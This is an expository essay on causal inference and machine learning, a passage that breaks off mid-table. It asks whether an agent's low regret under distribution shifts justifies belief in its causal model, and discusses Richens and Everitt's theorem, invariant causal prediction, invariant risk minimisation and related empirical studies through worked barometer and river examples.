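# When success under distribution shift justifies belief in a learned model's causal content

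## Causal models, distribution shifts and the inference in question

People train machine-learning systems on data collected under one set of conditions and then use them under others. In a distribution shift, the probabilities behind the training data no longer hold. Many systems fail when this happens. Those that succeed may have learned what causes what, since causal relations often stay the same when surface patterns change. Richens and Everitt (2024) developed this idea into a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They claim that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts "must have learned" a causal model of the process that generates its data. If they are right, an observer could form justified beliefs about causes by watching a system cope with change.

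Whether that follows depends on what "learned" means and on which changes the system coped with. The example of a weather instrument shows why.

### Seeing a low reading and setting one

Air pressure drives both barometer readings and storms, but the barometer does not affect the storms. A system that reads the barometer can still forecast storms well until somebody tampers with the instrument.

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) builds a small decision problem on this pattern. The example here uses its figures, with storms in place of rain. Pressure is low on half of all days, and the reading matches the pressure 90% of the time. A storm follows low pressure 90% of the time and high pressure 10% of the time.

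A causal model of this situation has two parts. One is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly causes: here, one arrow from pressure to reading and another from pressure to storm. ("Directly" is relative to the variables in the model. Put cloud cover between pressure and storms, and pressure is no longer a direct cause.) The other part is a probability for each variable given its direct causes, so that

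P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

Each factor stands for one mechanism. The factorization itself is ordinary statistics, and other graphs could yield the same joint distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), such a model's distinctively causal content comes from how it represents interventions. An intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves all the other mechanisms alone. This deletes that variable's factor from the formula and keeps the rest.

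A low reading is evidence of low pressure, so the probability of a storm given a low reading is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If someone instead *makes* the reading low, written do(reading = low), the factor linking reading to pressure is removed and the reading is no longer evidence about the pressure. The probability of a storm is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as on any other day. *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) describes such an intervention, in which someone builds an airtight box around the barometer and forces it to show a chosen pressure.

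Setting the barometer's needle by hand does not always count as an intervention. If the keeper checks the true pressure first and sets the needle to match, readings will still correlate with storms, and the reading will look like a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a case like this to argue that the setting must be independent of the pressure, for instance because a randomising device picks the value. The act of setting must also not affect the storm except through the reading.

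A rival model has only two variables, and in it the reading causes the storm. With the right frequencies, it fits every observation of readings and storms as well as the true model does. The two differ only on the tampered barometer, where the rival gives 0.82 and the true answer is 0.5. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, count a model as causal if it keeps interventions distinct from observations, whatever its formalism. By that standard the rival is also a causal model, though a false one.

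Ashton's experiment tested learning algorithms on this distinction. A simulated dog that cannot see the pressure can walk with a coat, walk without one, wait, or press a button that forces the barometer to read high. Ashton trained two standard reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from rewards, ten times each. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, ended up in all ten runs pressing the button whenever the reading was low and then walking without a coat, with a mean reward of 2.05. A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, waited in all ten runs for a genuine high reading, with a mean reward of 4.15. Ashton guesses that DQN's store mixed the rewards that followed genuine high readings with those that followed forced ones, while A2C's current policy already carried information about which buttons the dog had pressed. This would explain A2C's correct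 behavior by a feature of its training, without requiring A2C to represent pressure.

### Policy, utility and regret

In a simpler task, with no button and no waiting, a system decides each morning whether a walker takes a coat. Its policy is the rule that turns its inputs into that decision. Utility is the score of the outcome. Using Ashton's rewards, a coat in a storm scores 4, no coat on a fine day scores 8, and either mistake scores −8. An environment is one setting with its own probabilities, and a policy's regret is the difference between the best possible policy's expected utility in that environment and its own.

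The obvious policy is to choose a coat if the barometer reading is low and no coat if it is high. Here is how it performs in five environments, compared with the best alternative policy that sees the same reading.

| Environment | Following the barometer | Best policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 3.48 | 3.48 | 0 |
| Low pressure on nine days in ten | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Needle jammed at high | 0 | 0 | 0 |
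| Needle jammed at low | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dial reversed | −5.48 | 3.48 | 8.96 |

The zeros deserve more attention than the failures. The barometer-follower loses nothing when the climate changes. It also loses nothing when the needle is jammed at high, because a walker with no information does best to leave the coat at home, and a high reading prompts the same choice. An observer who tested only the top three environments would therefore see perfect performance under shift, including tampering, from a rule that doesn't distinguish seeing a reading from setting one.

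A policy can score zero in every row only if it responds to the tampering itself. Richens and Everitt allow for this by studying agents that know which shift has occurred but cannot retrain, so the policy takes both the reading and a description of the shift as input. Coping with unannounced shifts is harder, and it requires all the knowledge that this task requires.

### Which shifts are interventions

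All four changes in the table are interventions. Jamming the needle replaces the reading's mechanism with a constant. Reversing the dial applies a fixed map to whatever the reading would have been. Richens and Everitt call such changes local interventions, because the variable's new value can depend on its old value but on no other variable in the environment. The stormier climate is a mixture in which the pressure is forced low on four-fifths of days and left alone on the rest, so low pressure occurs on nine days in ten. Richens and Everitt's other examples include moving objects around in an image and adding noise to a system's inputs.

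People can easily misidentify what someone has intervened on. Jamming the barometer's needle moves P(storm | reading = low) from 0.82 to 0.5, which looks like a change in the storms. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) avoids this mistake by treating a shift in a conditional probability as a change to a variable's mechanism only after conditioning on the variables relevant to that mechanism. Here the relevant variable is pressure, and P(storm | pressure) hasn't changed.

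Unlike an intervention, selection bias distorts the data without changing any of the mechanisms that generate them. If a harbour office files a day's record only when the reading was low or a storm came, every filed day with a high reading is stormy, while only 82% of filed days with a low reading are. Anyone who learned from the files would conclude that a high reading is the surer sign of a storm, though neither the weather nor the instrument has changed. Low pressure also becomes more common, rising from 50% of all days to 84% of filed days. Among high-pressure days, the share with storms and the share with low readings each rise from 10% to 53% in the files. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) uses this pattern to diagnose selection bias. When the selection rule changes, all the variables that feed into it appear to shift together, whereas an ordinary intervention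 shifts one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged.

A changed set of variables falls outside as well. Move the system to a coast where sea temperature also drives storms, and its old model has no mechanism for sea temperature that anyone could replace. (Richens and Everitt also set aside changes to the utility function, such as a walker who comes to like getting wet.)

Whether a shift was an intervention depends on how it came about, and the data before and after may not be enough to tell. Richens and Everitt point out that mixtures of interventions can reproduce any joint distribution over the environment's variables, which must include the one in the harbour files. Two different interventions can also produce identical data, as *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) notes. If high and low pressure are equally common, swapping them changes no frequency.

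### Three things "causal content" can mean

If a system scores zero in every row, there are at least three answers to what it has, and people conflate them.

*Recoverable* content is whatever an observer can compute from the system's behaviour. If the system's decisions across many shifts determine the value of P(storm | do(reading = low)), that value is recoverable regardless of how the system works internally. Richens and Everitt's proof shows that causal content is recoverable in this sense. They say the agent has learned a policy that is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that each can be computed from the other, up to an error that shrinks with the regret.

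*Operative* content is what an internal state represents and the system uses. A barometer-reading network would have operative content if some pattern of its activity tracked the pressure and changing that pattern changed the coat decision in the way a change in pressure should.

*Stated* causal content consists of the answers a system gives to causal questions. Asked whether forcing a barometer's needle down would bring a storm, a system might correctly answer "no" because the answer was in a textbook it was trained on.

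Experiments on language models show gaps between these, mostly in tasks about plain facts rather than interventions. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier reading the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, separated dangerous from harmless medical cases almost perfectly (98.2% on a measure where 50% is chance). The model's written answers flagged 45.1% of the dangerous cases. The paper reports the difference as a 53-point gap, which is a loose comparison because the two figures measure different things. Still, in many cases, information that a classifier could extract clearly did not reach the output. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) concludes more generally that "decodability does not imply causal control".

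A model's stated content can also fail to match its actions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gave a model a gambling task that required working out which option to try next. The model's written rationales were correct 89% of the time, but it often failed to act on them. *The belief-action gap* describes three cases in which an agent moving through a grid correctly reported a wall in one direction and then chose that direction. Interviewing a model is therefore a poor test of the other two kinds of content.

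A model can also act sensibly on operative content that is wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded an agent's internal map of a grid and judged its moves against both that map and the real grid, because an agent can act reasonably on a mistaken map and still miss its goal.

### The inference, step by step

With these terms in place, the reasoning from robust success to belief runs as follows.

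1. The system kept its regret low over some set of distribution shifts. A critic can reply that testers see only a finite sample of shifts, and that some of them (the needle jammed at high) could never have exposed a fault.
2. Whatever keeps its regret low over such a set has a causal model of the variables that matter to the task. Against this, Lange and Kording cite model-free reinforcement learning, in which adaptive behaviour emerges with no explicit internal model.
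3. That model is approximately correct. The difficulty is that low regret leaves room for error, and Richens and Everitt grant that weak causal relations may be impossible to recover once regret is above zero.
4. So an observer who knows of the success is justified in believing what the model implies about interventions. Someone could accept everything above and still deny this, if the observer has no reason to think the tested shifts were of the right kind.

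Steps 1 and 2 are hard to satisfy together. With a small set of shifts, success is easy to check, but step 2 is false, as the top three rows of the table show. The set in Richens and Everitt's theorem contains every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. With a set that large, step 2 is proved for nearly all tasks of a certain class, but nobody could run the tests that step 1 needs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) raises a related worry: assuming that an agent behaves well under interventions is "tantamount" to assuming that it already has a causal model, so using that assumption to establish the model risks circularity. The more certain step 2 looks, the more of the conclusion may already be contained in step 1.

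In step 3, whether a model is "correct" can depend on what one plans to do. Weinberger argues in *Intervening and Letting Go* that some systems that settle into equilibrium have two incompatible causal models, one for when somebody holds a certain variable fixed and another for when they let it vary. The second wrongly predicts what happens when the variable is held fixed, but Weinberger denies that this makes it inadequate.

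Finally, whether a belief is justified is a separate question from whether it is true. A sailor with a good barometer and no sign of tampering is justified in expecting a storm when the needle drops, even if a prankster has jammed it and the sky stays clear. A passenger who expects a storm because of a dream is not justified, even if the storm comes. Step 3 concerns whether the model matches the environment, and step 4 concerns whether the observer's evidence justifies believing that it does. A system could carry an accurate causal model while its only observer has seen it work only on untouched instruments, and so has no grounds to prefer that model to its rival. A long and varied run of successes can also give good grounds for a belief that the next shift shows to be false. Long before anyone trained a neural network, philosophers of science were disputing how far predictive success can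 supply such grounds.

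## Invariance across environments as a sign of causation

Some philosophers and statisticians ask whether the relation behind a run of successes still holds when its surroundings change. The best-known version of this approach is James Woodward's, from *Making Things Happen* (2003). *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) quotes Woodward's central claim that a generalization describes a causal relationship if and only if it is "invariant under some appropriate set of interventions".

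A causal relation need only be invariant under some interventions. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it until the weight is heavy enough to damage the spring. The proportionality is causal even though it fails at that point. Woodward therefore treats invariance as a matter of degree. A relation need only hold approximately, and anyone who calls it invariant must specify under which changes it holds. Such a relation is useful for control. If the proportionality would still hold after we add weight, we can stretch the spring by adding weight.

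The relation between barometer readings and storms fails Woodward's test because it breaks down whenever someone moves the needle by hand. It holds under many other changes, such as a holiday that empties the coastal path of walkers, but these are irrelevant to the test because they aren't interventions on the reading.

An intervention on X must affect Y only through X, and checking this requires already knowing some causal facts. The interventionist account therefore can't define causation in non-causal terms, but it can still extend causal knowledge. For example, someone who knows that a randomising device sets a barometer's needle can find out whether the needle affects storms.

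### From the criterion to procedures

In 2016 the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen built a procedure on this idea, called *invariant causal prediction*. It uses data from several environments and does not require a record of what changed between them, provided that the mechanism producing the target stayed the same. Suppose someone wants to know whether pressure or the barometer reading, or both, cause storms, and has data from two climates. Pressure is low on half of all days in the first climate and on nine days in ten in the second.

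1. List every subset of the candidates: neither, the reading alone, the pressure alone, both.
2. For each subset, check whether the probability of a storm given those variables is the same in both climates. With neither, the frequency of storms rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so that subset fails. The reading alone fails too, because P(storm | reading = low) rises from 0.82 to 0.89. The pressure alone passes, at 0.9 for low pressure and 0.1 for high. Both together pass, since the reading adds nothing for someone who knows the pressure.
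3. Output the variables that belong to every passing subset. Here that is the pressure.

The last step is deliberately cautious. The true set of direct causes always passes, so any variable common to all the passing subsets must be a direct cause. This caution often leaves the output empty, according to Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* If the two environments had differed only in a jammed needle, storms would have been equally frequent in both, so the subset with neither variable would have passed and the output would have been empty.

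The barometer-following policy had zero regret in the stormier climate, among other environments. Its success there gave an observer no reason to doubt the rival model, in which the reading causes the storm. But if that model were right, P(storm | reading = low) would have stayed at 0.82, and it didn't. A test of invariance can therefore rule out a causal model under a shift even when the policy's performance under that shift gives no evidence against it.

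Testing every subset becomes impractical as inputs multiply (twenty inputs have over a million subsets), and in a photograph the relevant variables aren't single pixels anyway. *Invariant risk minimisation*, which Arjovsky, Lopez-Paz and two colleagues proposed in 2019, learns its features instead of selecting them. It splits a predictor into a map φ, which computes features from the raw input, and a map w, which turns the features into a prediction. Write w∘φ for the two in sequence and Rₑ for the average error in environment e. The objective is then:

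minimise over φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ)

subject to, for every training environment e: Rₑ(w∘φ) ≤ Rₑ(w′∘φ) for every alternative w′.

The sum rewards accuracy, and the constraint requires a single w to make the best use of the features in each environment separately. Grass behind a cow helps to identify the cow, but the best weight to give the grass depends on where people took the photographs. If φ includes the grass, no single w is best in every environment, so φ has to leave it out.

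### A case where the non-causal predictor wins

Lopez-Paz illustrates the method with an example from the 2019 paper. N(0, v) stands for a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, and e sets the environment:

X1 ~ N(0, e²)

Y = X1 + N(0, e²)

X2 = Y + N(0, 1)

For example, let Y be the level of a river at a bridge, X1 the rainfall upstream, and X2 the reading of a gauge on the bridge, each measured from its average. Rain raises the river, which raises the gauge reading. When e is large, the weather varies widely.

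A regression of Y on X1 alone gives X1 a weight of 1 in every environment. A regression on both inputs gives X1 the weight 1/(e² + 1) and X2 the weight e²/(e² + 1). At e = 1 these are 0.5 and 0.5, and at e = 2 they are 0.2 and 0.8. Invariant risk minimisation applied to data from both environments will therefore keep the rainfall and drop the gauge.

An ordinary regression at e = 2 produces the predictor 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2. If we use it in other environments without refitting, its error is 0.2 times the noise in the river minus 0.8 times the noise in the gauge, so its error variance is 0.04e² + 0.64. The causal predictor uses only rainfall, so its error is the river's noise, with variance e². The last column below shows the mean squared error of the two-input predictor after the gauge has slipped and reads 3 units too high.

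| Environment | Rainfall only (causal) | Both inputs, fitted at e = 2 | Both inputs, gauge reads 3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 6.41 |
| e = 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 6.44 |
| e = 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 6.56 |
| e = 10 | 100 | 4.64 | 10.40 |

When the gauge is working properly, the non-causal predictor does better than the causal one wherever e exceeds about 0.82. A tester who compared them at e = 1, 2 and 10 would find the non-causal predictor better each time, by a factor of more than 20 at e = 10, and would rank the wrong model first. The gauge is the better guide in those environments because the weather makes the river harder to predict from the rain, while the gauge stays just as precise.

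The two-input predictor can lose its advantage when the gauge's own mechanism shifts. If the gauge reads t units too high, the two-input predictor's error rises by 0.64t² and the causal predictor's error does not change. At e = 2 the two errors are equal when t is about 2.24. Above that, the causal predictor has the lower error, and the gap grows without limit as t increases. If someone wires the gauge backwards, so that X2 = −Y + N(0, 1), the two-input error becomes 5.8e² + 0.64, which is higher than the causal predictor's in every environment.

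Invariant causal prediction has trouble with this example because e also changes the river's own mechanism. The slope of Y on X1 is 1 in every environment, but the scatter around that line grows with e. A test that requires the whole distribution of Y given the chosen variables to match across environments would reject the rainfall and every other subset. Invariant risk minimisation, with squared error, compares only the best-fitting predictors, so it keeps the rainfall. Two reasonable readings of "the relation stays the same" therefore lead to different answers, even with only three variables.

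### Optimal in the worst case

Why should anyone prefer the causal predictor if it can lose so often? The usual defence is that it has the best worst case. Hold the river's noise at a fixed variance σ², and suppose somebody can force the two inputs to any values a1 and a2. A predictor with weights α1 and α2 then has the expected squared error

σ² + ((1 − α1)·a1 − α2·a2)².

An adversary who can choose a1 and a2 freely can make the error as large as they like, unless the weights are the causal ones, α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, which keep it at σ².

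In 2024 Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, gave the general statement, which they credit to Meinshausen (2018). If Q ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the inputs can produce, then

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))].

The causal coefficients are the ones that minimize the largest expected loss ℓ over all those distributions. The result assumes that the inputs include every direct cause of Y, that the mechanism producing Y never changes, and that the interventions may be arbitrarily large.

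People most often forget the last assumption. In the river example at e = 2, if the gauge can slip by at most T in either direction, the weights that minimize the worst-case error are 4/(5 + T²) on the gauge and the remainder on the rainfall. The gauge's weight is 0.8 for T = 0, about 0.44 for T = 2 and about 0.04 for T = 10. The worst-case errors are 0.80, 2.22 and 3.85, against 4 for the causal predictor. For every finite T, some non-causal predictor has a lower worst-case error than the causal one, and the best predictor approaches the causal one only as T grows without bound.

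Kostin and colleagues list several methods for such bounded shifts, including Rothenhäusler and colleagues' anchor regression. These methods deliberately keep some non-causal inputs. In synthetic experiments modelled on Rothenhäusler's, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy in new environments only when the shift was strong.

This limits what an observer can conclude from robustness. Seeing a system do as well as possible under gauge slips of up to 2 units gives no grounds for thinking that it ignores the gauge, because the best system for that range would rely on the gauge for almost half of its prediction.

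### The record on real data

Nastl and Hardt asked whether shifts in ordinary datasets are large enough, and of the right kind, for the worst-case argument to matter. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data that divided naturally into environments, such as by patients' race in a diabetes task. They relied on published research and a doctor's advice to classify the inputs. They called an input "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and the target has no plausible influence on it. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 inputs met this standard, including education and former smoking. The wider "arguably causal" class also included obesity and diet, which didn't meet the stricter standard because a diagnosis can change how people eat. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of inputs and tested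 them in environments left out of the training data.

In all 16 tasks, the models with every input were the most accurate, within error bars, in both the training environments and the new ones. The drop in accuracy between the two was significantly smaller with all inputs in 7 tasks. It was smaller with only the causal inputs in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone and so its predictions barely changed between environments. Five tasks had inputs that the target affects, such as high blood pressure when the target is diabetes. Adding those inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five, much like adding the gauge in the river example.

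Eight tasks had enough environments to train invariant risk minimisation and related methods, but none of these methods improved on standard models that used the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt say that this doesn't contradict the theory, and that its assumptions probably fail in such data. They used expert judgement to pick the causal inputs from the variables the datasets recorded, so direct causes may be missing, and the worst-case result doesn't apply to an incomplete set. They checked that misclassifying a single input would rarely change the outcome. They also offer a partial explanation. If the environments differ only in how often each combination of inputs occurs, the best predictor in one is the best in all, and leaving inputs out cannot improve prediction.

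In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the inputs that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the target, while many non-causal inputs barely shifted. They infer that the labels were wrong or that some unrecorded variable affected both input and target. That may well be right for place of birth. But if researchers always drew this inference, the link between causation and invariance would be impossible to refute, because anyone could dismiss a causal relation that shifts as mislabelled.

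Nastl and Hardt raise another explanation, that causal relations may be local. They note that smaller classes may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. Woodward can accept this, because a relation that holds under some interventions in Tennessee is causal there whatever happens in California. But then knowing that a relation is causal is a poor reason to expect it to hold elsewhere.

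Simulations show the causal predictor winning once the shift is severe. Machlanski and colleagues generated a target from one causal input and several others, and then reversed the sign of the others' contribution. Before the reversal the model with all inputs won, and after it the model with only the causal input did. (The demonstration is a little odd, because the "non-causal" inputs appear in the equation that generates the target. One could equally call them causes whose effect reversed.)

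Pichler and Hartig (2023) simulated a more realistic case in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* They trained models on an observational study of lung cancer and then used them to predict the results of a randomised trial. Models that used lung volume as well as smoking and diet were more accurate on new data from the observational study. Models restricted to smoking and diet were more accurate in the trial, where the selection of participants had broken the correlation between lung volume and smoking.

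### What a few examples from the new environment add

By June 2026 the debate had moved from whether causal knowledge helps to how much data a learner needs to benefit from it. Kostin and colleagues study a learner with plenty of data from old environments and a few labelled examples (cases with known answers) from one new environment. The learner uses the old data to fit a linear model to each of several subsets of inputs, then uses the new examples to choose among these models or combine them.

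Their illustration has four inputs, which stand for two causes of skin cancer and two symptoms:

Y = X1 + X2 + noise, X3 = Y + noise, X4 = Y + noise.

Every noise term has variance 1. In the new environment, X1, X2 and X3 each shift by an amount t, while the symptom X4 keeps its old mechanism. The model that uses only the two causes has an expected squared error of 1 for every t, and adding X4 reduces the error to 1/2 for every t. The model with all four inputs has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three when t is below about 1.22. Above that, the model with the causes and X4 has the lowest error. The purely causal model never has the lowest error, even though its error is invariant. An invariant predictor need not be a cause, since a variable's effects can be as stable as its causes.

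The number of labelled examples the learner needs to choose well depends on Δ, the gap in error between the best candidate and the next. Kostin and colleagues prove that a number proportional to 1/Δ, which also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, is enough if the old data are abundant and the new examples meet a minimum that depends on the number of inputs. They also prove a matching limit for two candidates, showing that no algorithm can reliably do as well as the better one with fewer than some constant times 1/Δ examples.

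In linear systems like this one, the error of a non-invariant model grows with t², so after a large shift a few examples are enough to reject it. After a small shift, the difference in error between invariant and non-invariant models may be too small to detect, but choosing the wrong one then adds little error. The gap between the two invariant models stays at 1/2 however large the shift, so a larger shift doesn't make it easier to tell the causes from the stable symptom.

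That last point bears directly on the inference from success to causal content. Severe shifts can show that a model relies only on stable relations, but it takes other evidence to show that those relations run from cause to effect. (An intervention on X4 would do it.)

### Which environments to compare

Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, concedes that there was limited evidence that the method outperformed ordinary training, though he now treats invariance as a mark of truth in general. He attributes the disappointing results to an optimisation problem so difficult that people had to use approximations, and to a weak training signal, since a label carries only a few bits of information. In an earlier comparison on image datasets, he and Gulrajani (2020) found that no method designed for new environments systematically outperformed ordinary training.

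Invariant risk minimisation can also enforce the wrong invariance. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched their class (0–4 or 5–9) 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 27.2% of the test digits correctly, and one trained with invariant risk minimisation classified fewer. According to the paper, this happened because the class determined the colour, whereas invariant risk minimisation enforced an invariance that belongs to a different causal structure. The paper's own method, which selects the invariance from the data, found the right structure in 92% of runs and reached 45.2% accuracy, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

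Invariance methods can also fail for reasons unrelated to optimisation. Suppose the training data for the skin-cancer example come from two environments that differ only in X1. Kostin and colleagues point out that every subset containing X1 passes the invariance test. Invariant causal prediction outputs X1 alone, and the error of a model built on X1 grows without limit as X2 shifts. The four-input model is equally good in both environments, so invariant risk minimisation returns what ordinary training would have returned. Both methods work as designed, but the training environments did not vary in the ways that matter under the later shift.

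It also matters which variable the shift affects. In 2020 Bengio and colleagues proposed fast adaptation as a related sign of causation. After a shift, the model with the correct arrows should adapt fastest because it has the fewest mechanisms to relearn. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) analysed this for one cause and one effect with K possible values each, using the squared distance between a model's old and new parameters as a proxy for the time it needs to adapt. When the shift changes the cause, this distance is at least K times as large for the model with the arrow reversed. When the shift changes the effect, the reversed model sometimes adapts faster. In simulations with K = 20 and one common way of generating the probabilities, it was faster on average. An even mixture of both kinds of shift still favoured the correct model,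 but someone who sees only a few shifts of unknown origin can't count on an even mixture.

An observer can also define the environments in a way that makes a true cause fail the invariance test. Suppose someone treats the harbour office's selective files as one environment and the full run of days as another. Storms at high pressure are far more common in the files, so pressure fails the test. This happens because the rule that defined the environment depended on the outcome the observer wanted to explain.

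Federica Russo, a philosopher of science whom Lopez-Paz quotes, says there is "no 'golden recipe'" for selecting environments. One response is to automate the choice. Lopez-Paz points to XRM, an algorithm he and others designed to discover environments within a dataset. XRM can only divide up the variation already in the dataset, so if the dataset has no photographs of cows on beaches, XRM can't supply them. Robert Nozick's response, which Lopez-Paz adopts, is that scientists learn which changes to test and what is invariant together, using each to revise the other. This describes well how a science matures, but it is little help to someone who must soon decide whether to trust a particular model.

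More practically, Kostin and colleagues propose collecting a few labelled examples from the environment where the model will work and using them to choose between the candidates. The guarantee then covers only that environment, so each new one needs its own examples.

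## Theorems that derive a causal model from robust success

Tests of invariance need data on how the variables behave in each environment. Other researchers have tried to prove that the decisions of an agent that copes with many environments are enough to determine a causal model. The best-known precursor to this work is the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it.

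Richens and Everitt point out that, strictly, the theorem proves only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and such a function can be trivial. For a walker who can see whether there is a storm, "wear a coat in a storm" is an optimal rule and a function of the weather, but it contains nothing about what causes storms. In a place without storms, "never wear a coat" is also optimal, and it is a constant function of the weather.

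A theorem needs a stronger assumption than good performance to derive a causal model. The forum post *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* classes Richens and Everitt's result as a "selection theorem", a type of theorem that aims to show that any agent selected by some criterion has some property. Here the criterion is low regret across a very large set of distribution shifts.

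### What Richens and Everitt assume and prove

The agent in these theorems makes one decision, and a utility function scores the outcome. The environment has a causal model whose variables each take finitely many values. These variables include every common cause of any two of them, although the agent may observe only a few. The theorems also require the following conditions.

- **The decision does not affect the environment.** More exactly, it affects nothing that in turn affects the utility. Wearing a coat doesn't change the weather, and labelling a photograph doesn't change what it shows.
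- **The best policy depends on the environment.** At least two distributions over the environment's variables must call for different policies. The walker who can see the storm fails this condition, since the same rule is best in every climate. The condition therefore rules out the trivial regulators above.
- **The agent knows which shift has occurred**, as noted earlier, and cannot retrain.
- **The observer knows the utility function**, and also which variables the environment contains.
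- **The agent succeeds under all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables.** These include interventions that hide some of the agent's usual inputs.

Suppose the agent has zero regret under every one of these shifts. Then, for almost all environments and utility functions, an observer who knows the agent's policies can compute the causal graph over all the variables that cause the utility, and every probability in it. If regret is at most δ, the observer can compute an approximate model. The error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

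Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with the correct causal model can compute the best policy under each shift. A slightly wrong model yields slightly worse policies. Together, the two results show that policy and model are informationally equivalent. The converse holds for any utility function on the same variables, so a model recovered from an agent's behaviour on one task is enough to solve other tasks in that environment.

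The causes of the utility include variables that affect it only indirectly, even through the agent's own decision. In the coat task, pressure, storms and barometer readings all qualify, the readings because they influence the decision. A perfectly robust agent can be ignorant of every variable that does not affect its score. One example is a ferry that stops running in storms, unless the walker cares about catching it. Intervening on the ferry changes neither what the walker sees nor the score, so the coat decisions carry no information about it.

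"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities and utilities, so an environment drawn from a smooth distribution over that space has probability 0 of being an exception. Richens and Everitt's example of an exception is a variable that changes the spread of another variable but not its average, in a task where only the average matters.

Suppose the walker has hay fever, and pollen takes one point off the score whether or not the walker wears a coat. Pollen is then a cause of the utility, but it never affects which decision is best, so no observer can learn how common pollen is from the walker's choices. Such an exact equality has probability zero in a utility function drawn at random, but people don't draw utility functions at random, and it is probably common in the tasks they set.

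### Reading probabilities off a change of decision

Decisions can reveal probabilities even though they contain no numbers. Suppose an agent guesses, without seeing anything first, whether a variable Y is 0 or 1, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Another variable X, also 0 or 1, may affect Y. An observer who can intervene on both variables but can't see either wants to know whether X affects Y.

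1. The observer forces X to 1 and tells the agent. The agent guesses that Y is 1. This shows only that Y is 1 at least half the time.
2. The observer now also forces Y to 0 with probability q, and tells the agent the value of q. At q = 0 the agent still guesses 1, and at q = 1 it must guess 0, so it switches somewhere in between.
3. Suppose it switches at q = 0.375. An agent with no regret switches where the two guesses are equally good, which is where Y is 1 exactly half the time. So (1 − q) × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5, and the probability is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
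4. The observer repeats this with X forced to 0. The agent switches at q = 1/6, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5/(5/6) = 0.6.
5. The two probabilities differ, so X affects Y.

The observer varies q by known amounts to infer a probability that the agent never states, much as someone can find out how confident a bettor is by changing the odds until the bettor switches sides.

The same method also works for variables further upstream. If the observer leaves X alone and the agent switches at q = 2/7, then P(Y = 1) = 0.7. That is halfway between 0.6 and 0.8, so X must be 1 half the time. The observer can infer this even though the agent has only ever guessed Y. Richens and Everitt's general proof works in this way. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back along the arrows one variable at a time, fixing the variables off the path under study. This blocks the other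 routes, so the procedure can tell a direct cause from an indirect one.

In the barometer example, the method finds no arrow from the reading to the storm. With the rewards used earlier, wearing a coat is the better choice when the probability of a storm exceeds 4/7. If the observer jams the needle at low and also forces a storm with probability q, a walker with no regret starts wearing the coat at q = 1/7, where the probability of a storm is 0.5 + 0.5/7 = 4/7. The walker switches at the same q when the needle is jammed at high, so the reading does not cause storms.

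All of this depends on knowing the utility function. If the agent actually scored 2 for correctly guessing 1 and 1 for correctly guessing 0, the two guesses would be equally good when Y is 1 a third of the time. The switch at 0.375 would then imply a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.8, and the switch at 1/6 a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.6. An observer who assumed the wrong utility function would still find that X affects Y in this case, but would get both probabilities wrong even if the agent were flawless.

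### When the agent makes mistakes

An imperfect agent can switch too early or too late. In the guessing task, the regret from the worse guess is the difference between the probabilities of Y = 1 and Y = 0. If regret never exceeds δ, that difference is at most δ at the switching point, so the true probability lies between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times the observer's estimate. The switching points above give the following ranges.

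| Regret at most | P(Y = 1) with X forced to 1 | P(Y = 1) with X forced to 0 | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.72–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 | No |
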